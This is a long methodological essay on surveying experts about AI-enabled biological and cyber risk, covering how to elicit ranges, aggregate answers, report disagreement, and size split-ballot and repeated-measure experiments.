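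Experiments disagree about how often seeing other people's answers makes a group converge without becoming more accurate. Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, had 144 students answer factual questions several times in a row. Those who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's answers did not become more accurate. The same effect in a risk survey would make the estimate look more reliable without improving it, because readers would see a narrower spread and respondents would be surer of themselves.

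Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) got a better result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, an experiment with 1,360 people. When all participants had equal influence, the group's average improved, because people whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less. When one person was connected to everybody else, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

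Reviews of the Delphi method are similarly divided. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Fred Woudenberg's earlier review, *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), found no evidence that the method is more accurate than others and attributed the consensus among participants mainly to pressure to conform. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Anca Hanea and others as evidence that discussion improves accuracy in the IDEA protocol.

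Discussion has also helped in real forecasting. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, found that people randomly assigned to teams forecast more accurately than people who worked alone. These forecasters regularly learned how their earlier predictions had turned out, so they could judge whose arguments deserved attention. A panel on AI-enabled epidemics has no such record of outcomes.

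In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts still disagreed about the largest risks after months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. If one group had adopted the other's position, the panel would have agreed more, but there is no evidence that its forecasts would have been more accurate.

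The improvement that Becker and colleagues found depends on well-informed people keeping their estimates while others move towards them. In surveys of uplift, the people who seem best informed may not be the most accurate. On the panel of Parry and colleagues, virologists had the most relevant laboratory experience, but their forecasts of the trial were the furthest from the result. If the panelists had discussed the trial beforehand and known each other's professions, the others could reasonably have deferred to the virologists. The panel's median forecast, already too high, would then have moved even further from the result.

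Nobody has tested this directly, because Parry and colleagues showed the panel its own forecasts of the trial and then revealed the result without asking for a second forecast in between. A future trial could easily add that step to test whether feedback from other panellists makes forecasts of laboratory uplift more accurate, though this would not show whether it does the same for estimates of epidemics.

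## Combining the answers and reporting disagreement

When a survey closes, the researchers have a best guess from each respondent and usually a range as well, but most readers will see only one figure. The same answers can produce figures that differ several-fold, depending on how the researchers combine them.

### Two ways to ask for a range

Righetti asked respondents for a 5th and a 95th percentile for each part of the model, and the software filled in the values between them, by default with a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Every range represents the same level of confidence, so their widths are easy to compare. But people are bad at producing a range for a set level of confidence. Joshua Klayman and colleagues found in *Overconfidence* (1999) that 90% ranges contained the correct answer only about half the time.

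The IDEA protocol uses a four-step form instead. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then state how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Murray and colleagues used this form in their ransomware study.

Limited evidence suggests that the four-step form reduces overconfidence. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) ran three studies with 21 to 34 specialists each, who predicted rates of infectious disease or the size of marine invertebrate populations. Ranges that should have contained 80% of the true values contained 68%. In two of the studies, the four-step form appeared to produce less overconfidence than a form with a set confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the real advantage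 could be close to zero.

Members of the public did slightly worse. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reported three online experiments with the four-step form. After every range was converted to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth 62% to 67% of the time. Some versions of the form ask for the limits before the best guess, so that people don't anchor on the guess. Mandel and colleagues randomised this order and found that it made no difference to how often the ranges contained the truth.

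Their data also show how easily people misuse the form. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the answer sets were incomplete or contradictory, for example with a best guess outside the range. After the researchers added reminders and moved the task to the start of the survey, the share fell to 11%. Software that rejects a contradictory range as soon as someone enters it would prevent most of these errors.

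With the four-step form, one expert's range may represent 60% confidence and another's 95%, so researchers have to convert them before comparing widths. If B is the best guess, L and U the lowest and highest values, C the stated confidence and S the level the researchers want, Mandel and colleagues use:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Stretching a range linearly works badly for small probabilities. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.3%, with a range of 0.01% to 2% and 60% confidence. Stretching that range linearly to 90% confidence gives −0.135% to 2.85%, but a probability can't be negative. Stretching it on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.002% to 5.2%, which is possible. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 100%.

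It is unclear how far the evidence on overconfidence applies to surveys of uplift. Researchers can check an expert's range for the number of marine invertebrates by counting them, but they can't check a range for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, because nobody will ever observe the true chance. Experts' ranges for uplift are probably too narrow as well, but there is no good basis for widening them by a standard factor.

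### Outliers and the width of their ranges

When the true values are unknown, researchers can at least check whether experts give wider ranges when they disagree with everyone else. Knowing that eight informed colleagues disagree is a reason to be less certain. Among the nine experts in the ransomware study, the correlation between disagreement and range width varied widely, from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

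Murray and colleagues infer that some experts adjust their ranges appropriately, while others may be consistently overconfident or underconfident. But even a perfect correlation doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough. An expert whose best guesses are 5, 10 and 20 percentage points from the group's average, with ranges 1, 2 and 4 points wide, would have a correlation of 1, even though none of those ranges would come close to the average.

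The width measure is also a problem because it ignores stated confidence. It is the highest value minus the lowest, so a range that an expert was 60% sure of counts the same as an equally wide one they were 95% sure of. An expert's answers about damage, in dollars, also have far larger widths and distances than their answers about probabilities. If both kinds went into one correlation without rescaling, the difference in units alone would raise the score.

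Murray and colleagues also point out that the test assumes everyone has the same information. An expert who knows something the others don't may be right to give a narrow range far from the average. The scores are useful for choosing whom to question in the discussion, but they would be a poor basis for weighting the experts.

### One panel, three headline figures

Suppose five experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is about 0.31%. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 2.3%.

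If the highest answer rose from 10% to 50%, the median would stay the same, the geometric mean would rise to 0.43%, and the arithmetic mean would rise to 10.3%. The geometric mean is the centre of the answers in terms of ratios, so an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. It becomes zero if anyone answers zero, so researchers have to decide in advance how to treat zeros. The arithmetic mean is the probability someone should use if they think each expert is equally likely to be right.

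The choice also affects uplift. Suppose the same five experts, in the same order, give 0.01%, 0.2%, 1.5%, 3% and 12% for a world with a certain AI capability:

| Rule | Without the capability | With the capability | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points |
| Geometric mean | 0.31% | 0.64% | 2 | 0.33 points |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.5 | 1.1 points |

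The experts' own ratios are 1, 2, 5, 3 and 1.2, so the typical expert thinks the capability doubles the risk. The medians give a fivefold increase because the expert in the middle happens to expect the most uplift. The geometric mean doesn't have this problem, because the ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios. Similarly, the difference between two arithmetic means is the mean of the individual differences, whereas medians have neither property.

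### When expected harm calls for the mean

If the epidemic in this example would kill 100,000 people, the median implies 300 expected deaths a year and the arithmetic mean about 2,300. A government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it would prevent should normally use the mean, because a small chance that the most worried expert is right adds a lot of expected harm that the median does not reflect.

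Whether the mean is a good summary depends on why the experts disagree. If they have different theories of how attacks happen and any of them could be right, averaging their probabilities makes sense. But some of the spread may come from people who share a vague belief and turn it into numbers differently. The large gap between answers given in percentages and answers given in odds suggests this. With these errors, people are probably about as likely to overstate the shared belief by a given factor as to understate it by the same factor, so the median or the geometric mean would estimate it better. No survey of uplift has separated the two causes of disagreement.

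The mean also gives one person a lot of influence. In the example, the expert who answered 10% accounts for 88% of the mean. Researchers who publish a mean should state how much of it comes from the highest answer and check that this respondent understood the question. The median is still the better choice for describing what the panel thinks.

Even for a single expert, the best guess can be far from the mean. A log-normal curve with a 90% range from 0.01% to 1% has a median of 0.1% but a mean of about 0.27%. Murray and colleagues treat best guesses as the most likely values, because studies suggest that this is what experts tend to report. They warn that combining most likely values directly across experts and risk factors is statistically unsound, so they first fit a curve to each answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the curve's mean is:

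mean = (lowest possible + 4 × most likely + highest possible) / 6

If an expert's curve runs from 50 to 1,000 attackers and peaks at 100, the mean is about 242.

Rare disasters can dominate expected harm in the same way. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills. Most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

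SaferAI's ranges capture this only partly. Murray and colleagues explain in their methods paper that a range represents an expert's uncertainty about the average value, rather than how much damage varies between attacks. They expect this approach to underestimate the total risk when a few attacks do most of the damage, and recommend modelling extreme cases separately. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which doesn't require averaging over the worst cases.

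### How a combined range can hide disagreement

Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 0.01% to 0.1% and another gives 1% to 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the two lower limits and of the two upper limits produces a combined range of 0.1% to 1%. Each expert gives at most a 5% chance to values in that range, even though it looks like a moderate position.

A mixture avoids this by giving each expert's curve half of the total probability. If both curves are log-normal, the mixture's 90% range runs from about 0.013% to 7.8%, with only 5% of the probability between 0.1% and 1%. Its median is still about 0.3%, which both experts consider unlikely, so researchers should show the whole curve with its two peaks.

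A mixture doesn't show whether its width comes from disagreement or from individual doubt. On a logarithmic scale, researchers can separate the two:

total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' means

In this example, disagreement accounts for about 92% of the total. Two experts who both gave a range of about 0.01% to 10% could produce a combined range of similar width without disagreeing. The first case calls for discussion between the experts, and the second for better evidence.

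Righetti combined ranges by taking the median of the respondents' 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles separately. This gave the six experts a range of 0.01% to 1% for the yearly chance of an epidemic without further AI progress, and 0.08% to 4.3% with AI coaching. These ranges show how unsure a typical expert is, but they could be the same whether or not the experts agreed.

A range made from the median lower and upper limits can leave out one side of a divided panel completely. If six of eleven respondents gave a range of 0.01% to 0.1% and five gave 1% to 10%, the medians would be 0.01% and 0.1%. If one of the six switched sides, both medians would rise a hundredfold. Righetti also plots each respondent's range, so readers can see that some don't overlap. Anyone who quotes only the combined range leaves out this disagreement.

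SaferAI used a mixture. Murray and colleagues had a computer repeatedly choose one of the nine experts at random, draw all the values in the risk model from that expert's curves and calculate the yearly damage. Using one expert at a time preserves the connections between a person's answers. Suppose one of two experts thinks that AI multiplies each of three risk factors by ten and the other expects no effect. Choosing a whole expert each time gives a total multiplier of either 1,000 or 1, with an average of about 500. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would give an average of about 166, and six of the eight equally likely combinations would match neither expert's view.

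In the ransomware study, the mixture preserved a long tail of high estimates. The headline figure, the human experts' mean increase in total risk, was higher than at least three-quarters of the combined distribution. A reader who took it as the typical expert's view would overestimate how worried the panel was.

Mixtures also help correct overconfidence. In *Combining Interval Forecasts* (2017), Anil Gaba, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler asked 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm for 90% ranges. Taking the median of the analysts' lower and upper limits gave ranges that were still too narrow, even with 20 analysts. Averaging their probabilities, as a mixture does, reduced the overconfidence considerably. But if the individual ranges are already about right, a mixture will tend to be too wide. A mixture seems the better default for surveys of uplift, where ranges are probably too narrow and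 disagreements are large.

### The error of a median and the spread of opinion

A median from nine people might have been different with another nine. Statisticians can estimate this sampling error without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If researchers choose respondents at random from a large population of experts, each answer has a 50% chance of being below the population's median. The interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest of nine answers misses that median only if at most one answer is below it or at most one is above it. Of the 512 equally likely patterns of "above" and "below", 20 meet this condition:

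confidence = 1 − 20/512 ≈ 96%

With five respondents, the range from the lowest to the highest answer is about a 94% confidence interval for the median among all experts. In the earlier example, that range is 0.01% to 10%, so the sample median of 0.3% is very weak evidence of what most experts think.

Larger panels reduce this error but not the spread of opinion. With 77 respondents, as in the survey that accompanied the laboratory trial, a 96% interval for the median runs from about the 30th to the 48th ranked answer, while the middle half of the answers runs from about the 20th to the 58th. If the panel were ten times as large, the interval for the median would cover a much smaller share of the answers, but the middle half would still cover 50% of them. A survey can therefore measure the median opinion precisely even when experts disagree by a factor of 200, and a narrow error bar around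 that median could easily make readers think the experts agree.

Real panels also break the assumptions behind the calculation. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine volunteered, so the 96% doesn't apply to cybersecurity experts in general. Discussion makes answers less independent. In the malware pilot, the final estimates for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, with a median of 70%. If the group with the low estimates had contained three of the five experts instead of two, the median would probably have been about 38%. Even a perfect estimate of the median opinion may be far from the true risk.

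### What to publish

Readers can check the effect of these choices only if they have the data. A report on a survey of uplift should include:

- Every answer, without names but with a code that links each person's answers. Readers can then calculate uplift for each respondent and try other ways of combining the answers.
- The answers from both rounds. The malware pilot's appendix lists them, which is how readers can see that its two groups moved further apart on some tasks.
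- The number of answers that the researchers excluded or queried, the reasons, and the result with and without them. In the malware pilot, the seven first estimates for the easiest task average 35%. Without the one answer of 75%, they average 28%, while the median hardly moves.
- The exact wording of each question and everything respondents saw before answering, including supplied baselines, examples and default curves.
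- The rule for combining the answers, with evidence that the researchers chose it before seeing them.

Asking respondents to check their answers deserves as much attention as excluding answers. Righetti contacted respondents whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies and asked whether they wanted to update them. This is a sensible way to catch a misplaced zero, but a respondent could take the message as a hint that their estimate is too extreme. Publishing the original and corrected answers would show whether the corrections mostly moved towards the median.

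Much of this is already practical. Righetti printed the instructions, named the respondents and plotted their individual ranges without names. The main difficulty is privacy, especially on a small panel whose members are named. Researchers can reduce the risk by leaving job titles out of the file and publishing the written reasons separately, without the codes. They should also tell respondents before the survey what they will publish, since someone who learns only afterwards may reasonably refuse.

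## Testing whether the design produced the result

Publishing every answer lets readers combine them in other ways, but readers still can't tell how the same panel would have answered a differently worded question. Researchers have to vary the design deliberately to find out. This usually takes more respondents than a panel has, so it makes sense to start with checks that need only a few people or a second look at the answers.

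### Pilot interviews

In a pilot interview, someone answers a draft of the questionnaire while thinking aloud. The interviewer can then ask them to restate each question in their own words and describe the attacker, AI system and defences they had in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports such interviews with six experts from AI research, policy and industry. The interviews led the researchers to revise the thresholds for the levels of harm, but confirmed that the five-year period was suitable.

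Six interviews will catch common misreadings but can easily miss rarer ones. If a share q of respondents would misread a question, the chance that at least one of n interviewees does so is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Two of the seven people who completed the malware pilot survey by Murray and colleagues had misread it. At that rate, six interviews would have had an 87% chance of including at least one person who misread it. For a misreading that affects one person in ten, the chance is only 47%, and reaching 90% would take 22 interviews. Experts are scarce, and those interviewed can't join the panel as newcomers afterwards, so graduate students could test much of the wording instead.

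Vetting doesn't always catch ambiguous questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey. The researchers excluded a question about the use of AI in school classrooms because panellists had interpreted it in opposing ways despite extensive vetting.

Researchers can use language models to screen question wording before interviewing people. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) tests prompts that have a model list up to five features of a question that respondents could interpret differently. This costs almost nothing, but some of the listed ambiguities may never mislead a human. For example, the ransom question confused the simulated experts of Lorenz and Fritz, but most of the human experts had presumably understood it, since GPT-5.1's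 estimates came close to the human median once the wording was clearer.

### Coherence checks and repeated questions

A coherence check looks for answers that can't all be true. Suppose a respondent puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI reaches some capability. This person can't give the capability more than a 20% chance, because at 20% the scenario with the capability already accounts for the whole 0.3%. In general, with E for the epidemic and C for the capability:

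P(C) ≤ P(E) / P(E | C)

Someone who answers 40% has either made a mistake or understood one of the three questions differently, and researchers can ask which. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because someone who misreads all three questions in the same way will also pass.

Murphy and colleagues checked that each panellist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were in ascending order and that the values were possible. They removed or adjusted fewer than 1% of forecasts. For example, when panellists predicted that the best AI score on a mathematics benchmark would be below the 19% that a model had already reached, the researchers raised the forecast to 19%. These panellists had probably misunderstood the question, so it would have been useful to report how many there were.

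Repeating a question shows how stable one person's answer is. This matters for a question such as the one about outbreak risk from Parry and colleagues, where the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle half is 1.35 standard deviations wide, so:

standard deviation = log₁₀(200) / 1.35 ≈ 1.7 powers of ten

Now suppose researchers repeat the question after a week, and the difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of three. The error variance of a single answer is half the variance of that difference, which would account for only 4% of the variance in the panel's answers. For momentary error to account for half, the standard deviation of the difference would have to be equivalent to a factor of about 50. Unless respondents are that inconsistent, most of the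 spread comes from differences in their views or in how they understand the question.

No survey of uplift has published a clean test of whether experts give the same answer when asked the same question twice. The panel of Parry and colleagues answered twice, but received new information in between. Even so, 30 of the 65 people gave the same answer three months later, which suggests the answers are fairly stable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first repeat of a LEAP question, which panellists originally answered in the summer of 2025. After that long a gap, changes of opinion are hard to separate from momentary error. A gap of one or two weeks would be better, because people may forget their exact number but have less time to change their minds.

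### How large a split-ballot experiment has to be

Random assignment means that, apart from the version they see, the two groups in a split-ballot experiment differ only by luck. For answers on a logarithmic scale, the number of people needed for each version is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. A threefold shift is 0.48 powers of ten. With the standard deviation of 1.7, detecting it takes about 200 people per version, or 400 in total. Detecting a tenfold shift takes about 46 per version.

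The six main surveys of uplift had panels of seven to 77 people. If Parry and colleagues had divided their 77 respondents between two wordings, they could have reliably detected only a shift of about twelvefold or more. A result of "no difference" would have been weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter, because the 95% interval would have extended almost sixfold in either direction.

Experiments on the public are often much larger than those on experts. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tests whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, aimed for 300 people in each of three groups. That gives 80% power to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, which would be about a 2.5-fold shift on the outbreak question.

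Detecting a shift takes fewer people when their answers vary less. In the malware pilot, the five experts' first estimates for the hardest task had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. At that spread, detecting a ten-point shift would take about 52 people per version, still about ten times as many as the pilot had.

A design can also change the spread without shifting the median, and large changes of this kind are easier to detect. If k is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the number needed for each version is approximately:

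n = 1 + (2.8 / ln k)²

Detecting a halved standard deviation requires about 18 people per version. On the outbreak question, a reduction that large would narrow the range of the middle half of the answers from a factor of 200 to a factor of 14. Detecting a reduction of a quarter requires about 96 people per version. A panel of 77 could therefore test whether a more precise definition removes much of the disagreement, even though it couldn't detect a threefold shift in the answers. The formula for these sample sizes depends heavily on the answers following a bell curve, and a few answers very close to zero could make it inaccurate.

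A study needs even more experts if they discuss their answers. By the end of the malware pilot, the members of each group agreed so closely that a group of five would have given about as much information as one person. Researchers who want to test a wording should compare answers given before any discussion. To test the effect of discussion itself, they have to randomly assign whole groups and count each group as one observation.

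Running more tests also makes false alarms more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. *The As-If Machine* registered its main hypotheses in advance and labelled several other analyses exploratory, which makes it easier to judge how seriously to take each result.

A split ballot can also show that a secondary finding depends on the question format. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers to guess when other AI researchers expected AI with subjective experience to exist. In the version with fixed dates, the average guess for the others' median probability by 2034 was 44%, but the actual median was 25%. In the version with fixed probabilities, the average guess for the year in which the others would see a 50% chance was 2074, but the actual median was 2050. The first result suggests that AI researchers think their colleagues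 expect such AI sooner than they do, and the second suggests the opposite, a conflict that a survey with only one version would have missed.

### Asking each person both versions

Asking everyone both versions removes most of the differences between people from the comparison. If r is the correlation between a person's two answers, the total number of people needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × SD² × (1 − r) / shift²

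If the correlation between each person's two answers is 0.9, about 20 people are enough to detect a threefold shift. If it is 0.5, 100 people are needed. A correlation of 0.9 is not especially demanding, because it allows about a third of people to give two answers that differ by more than a factor of six, apart from the shift itself.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a small experiment of this type, in which people rated prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Across two pairs of prompts, the average rating shifted by 17.7 points, and one of the two shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Only about 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more, so a few must have changed theirs by much more than the average. A split ballot would not have revealed this, because each person sees only one version.

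The main weakness of asking the same person both versions of a question is that the first answer can influence the second. People who notice the similarity may repeat their number to seem consistent, or change it because they assume the researchers expect a difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* avoided this problem by giving each participant the same format throughout, partly to minimise confusion.

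Researchers can counterbalance the order by showing half of the respondents version A first and the other half version B first. This corrects for a general drift between first and second answers. Suppose B triples people's estimates, but everyone also halves their second answer after thinking about the subject for longer. Those who see A first will show a 1.5-fold effect, and those who see B first will show a sixfold effect. The geometric mean of the two is three, the correct figure.

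Counterbalancing doesn't correct for a pull towards the first answer. If everyone's second answer moves halfway back to their first on a logarithmic scale, both orders will show a 1.7-fold effect. Both understate the true effect, so their agreement isn't evidence that the estimate is right. Comparing only the first answers avoids this error, but it turns the study back into a split ballot, which requires 400 people.

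Some changes also can't be reversed, because respondents who have seen an author's estimate or the rest of the panel's answers can't forget them before answering the neutral version. In these cases, everyone can answer the neutral version first. A random half then sees the estimate or the panel's answers, the other half sees something neutral, and everyone answers again. Researchers compare how much each half's answers changed.

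The table gives the total number of people needed for the outbreak question, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between a person's two answers in designs where people answer twice. The smallest figures are slightly too low because the formulas are approximations for large samples.

| Design | Twofold shift | Threefold shift | Tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person answers one version | 1,000 | 400 | 92 |
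| Everyone answers the neutral version, then half see the anchor or feedback | 200 | 80 | 18 |
| Each person answers both versions | 50 | 20 | 5 |

The design in the second row seems the most practical for testing anchors and feedback, because its sample of 80 people is close to the size of the largest uplift panel. Parry and colleagues could have told all 65 returning respondents the trial results but shown the other forecasts to only a random half. The smallest shift they could have detected this way is about 3.4-fold, far larger than the actual fall in the median.

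Asking for second answers takes up respondents' time. Each expert in SaferAI's ransomware study already had to give up to 50 estimates per round, so repeating every question in another version would have raised the maximum to 100. It would be better to repeat only the two or three questions that most affect the final figure.

### Trials on the public and on language models

Non-experts are cheaper to survey than experts and much easier to find. LEAP pays members of the public $8 per survey and experts about $167. At those rates, a split ballot with 400 people would cost $3,200 with the public and about $67,000 with experts, assuming 400 suitable experts exist and agree to take part.

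A trial on the public can show which versions of a question are most likely to distort answers, but it can't show how much to correct the experts' answers. In the experiment with estate agents, an anchor influenced professionals nearly as much as students, but people who work with probabilities may react less to a change from percentages to odds. Experts can also be more sensitive than the public. A virologist may see an important difference between "make a virus" and "make a transmissible virus", while other people treat the phrases as equivalent. Finding no effect among 1,000 members of the public is therefore only weak evidence that experts would be unaffected.

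Simulated respondents are cheaper still, but small changes in wording can reverse their framing effects. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) asked a language model, Muse Glimmer, to choose between two flights, and tested the effect of adding the word "only" before the price of a flight. With the original wording, this raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. The study then repeated the test with 1,024 wordings, made by combining ten small changes in presentation. Adding "only" raised the probability in 347 of them and lowered it in a larger number, and the average effect was close to zero. Testing a framing on a language model therefore requires many wordings, and even a stable result may not apply to people. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* had similar doubts about simulated experts, because little evidence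 shows that their answers are valid, but were keen to see the method tested.

### What researchers have tested on uplift panels

No published study appears to have randomly varied the wording, anchors or feedback within a panel of human experts on biological or cyber uplift. The published summaries of the two largest biology surveys, Williams et al. and Parry et al., don't mention such a test.

The two groups in the malware pilot reached different conclusions from the same material, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the groups at random. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransom question was closer to a test of wording, though its respondents were language models.

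Lorenz and Fritz also analysed the human answers from the ransomware study. On their measure, the spread within the panel fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. All the experts had seen the feedback, so nobody knows how much the spread would have fallen if they had thought about the questions again without it.

The best first test would probably use a question whose answer researchers will soon learn, such as the result of the next laboratory trial. Most framing experiments can show that two versions of a question give different answers, but not which version is better. If half of a panel forecast the trial's result in percentages and the other half in numbers of people out of 100, researchers could see both whether the forecasts differed and which group came closer. One trial wouldn't be enough to establish which format is more accurate, since a format that lowers estimates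 will look accurate whenever the result is low.

### Splitting the variation

Researchers can extend the split between individual doubt and disagreement by separating out groups of respondents, such as professions:

total variance = variance between groups + variance between people within groups + average variance within a person

In LEAP, for example, panellists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and combined the curves into a mixture with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance and disagreement for 47%. A typical person's curve had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the averages of different people's curves had a standard deviation of about 15. Across all the questions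 that asked for ranges, 49% of the variance was within people and 51% was between them.

LEAP's experts come from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Differences between these groups were small and rarely significant, so most of the 51% must be disagreement among people in the same field. By contrast, nearly all the variance in the malware pilot's final answers was between the two discussion groups.

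The half-and-half split may not apply to surveys of uplift. Nobody gave percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so the tails came from fitted curves, and a small change in the tails can add a lot of variance. The split also depends on the scale, because on a linear scale a few high answers about a rare catastrophe would dominate the variance. A logarithmic scale is more informative.

A rough calculation for epidemics gives a very different split from LEAP's. Righetti's typical respondent gave a 90% range spanning a factor of 100, or a standard deviation of about 0.6 powers of ten. Combined with the standard deviation of 1.7 between respondents in Parry and colleagues, disagreement would account for almost 90% of the variance. The two figures come from different panels and questions, so the exact share is unreliable, but individual doubt would have to be much larger to match LEAP's split.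 Parry and colleagues could have measured individual doubt by asking each respondent for a range around the outbreak estimate.

Measuring only individual uncertainty or only disagreement between respondents is risky, because the two don't necessarily rise and fall together. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) found no economically significant relationship between them in forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Uncertainty depended strongly on the respondent, and disagreement on the date of the survey.

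The share attributed to disagreement includes momentary error. If repeated answers correlated at 0.9, about five of LEAP's 51 percentage points would be error and 46 would be stable differences between people, which could still include different readings of the question. Written reasons may not explain these differences. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons given in the human and simulated ransomware panels into 11 patterns, such as starting from the baseline or stressing technical limits. These patterns explained only about 2% of the variance beyond what the panel and task explained.

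In a split-ballot experiment, each version of the question is another group in the formula. If half of a panel saw a wording that tripled their estimates of outbreak risk, the wording would account for only about 2% of the variance in the combined answers. A tenfold effect would account for about 8%.
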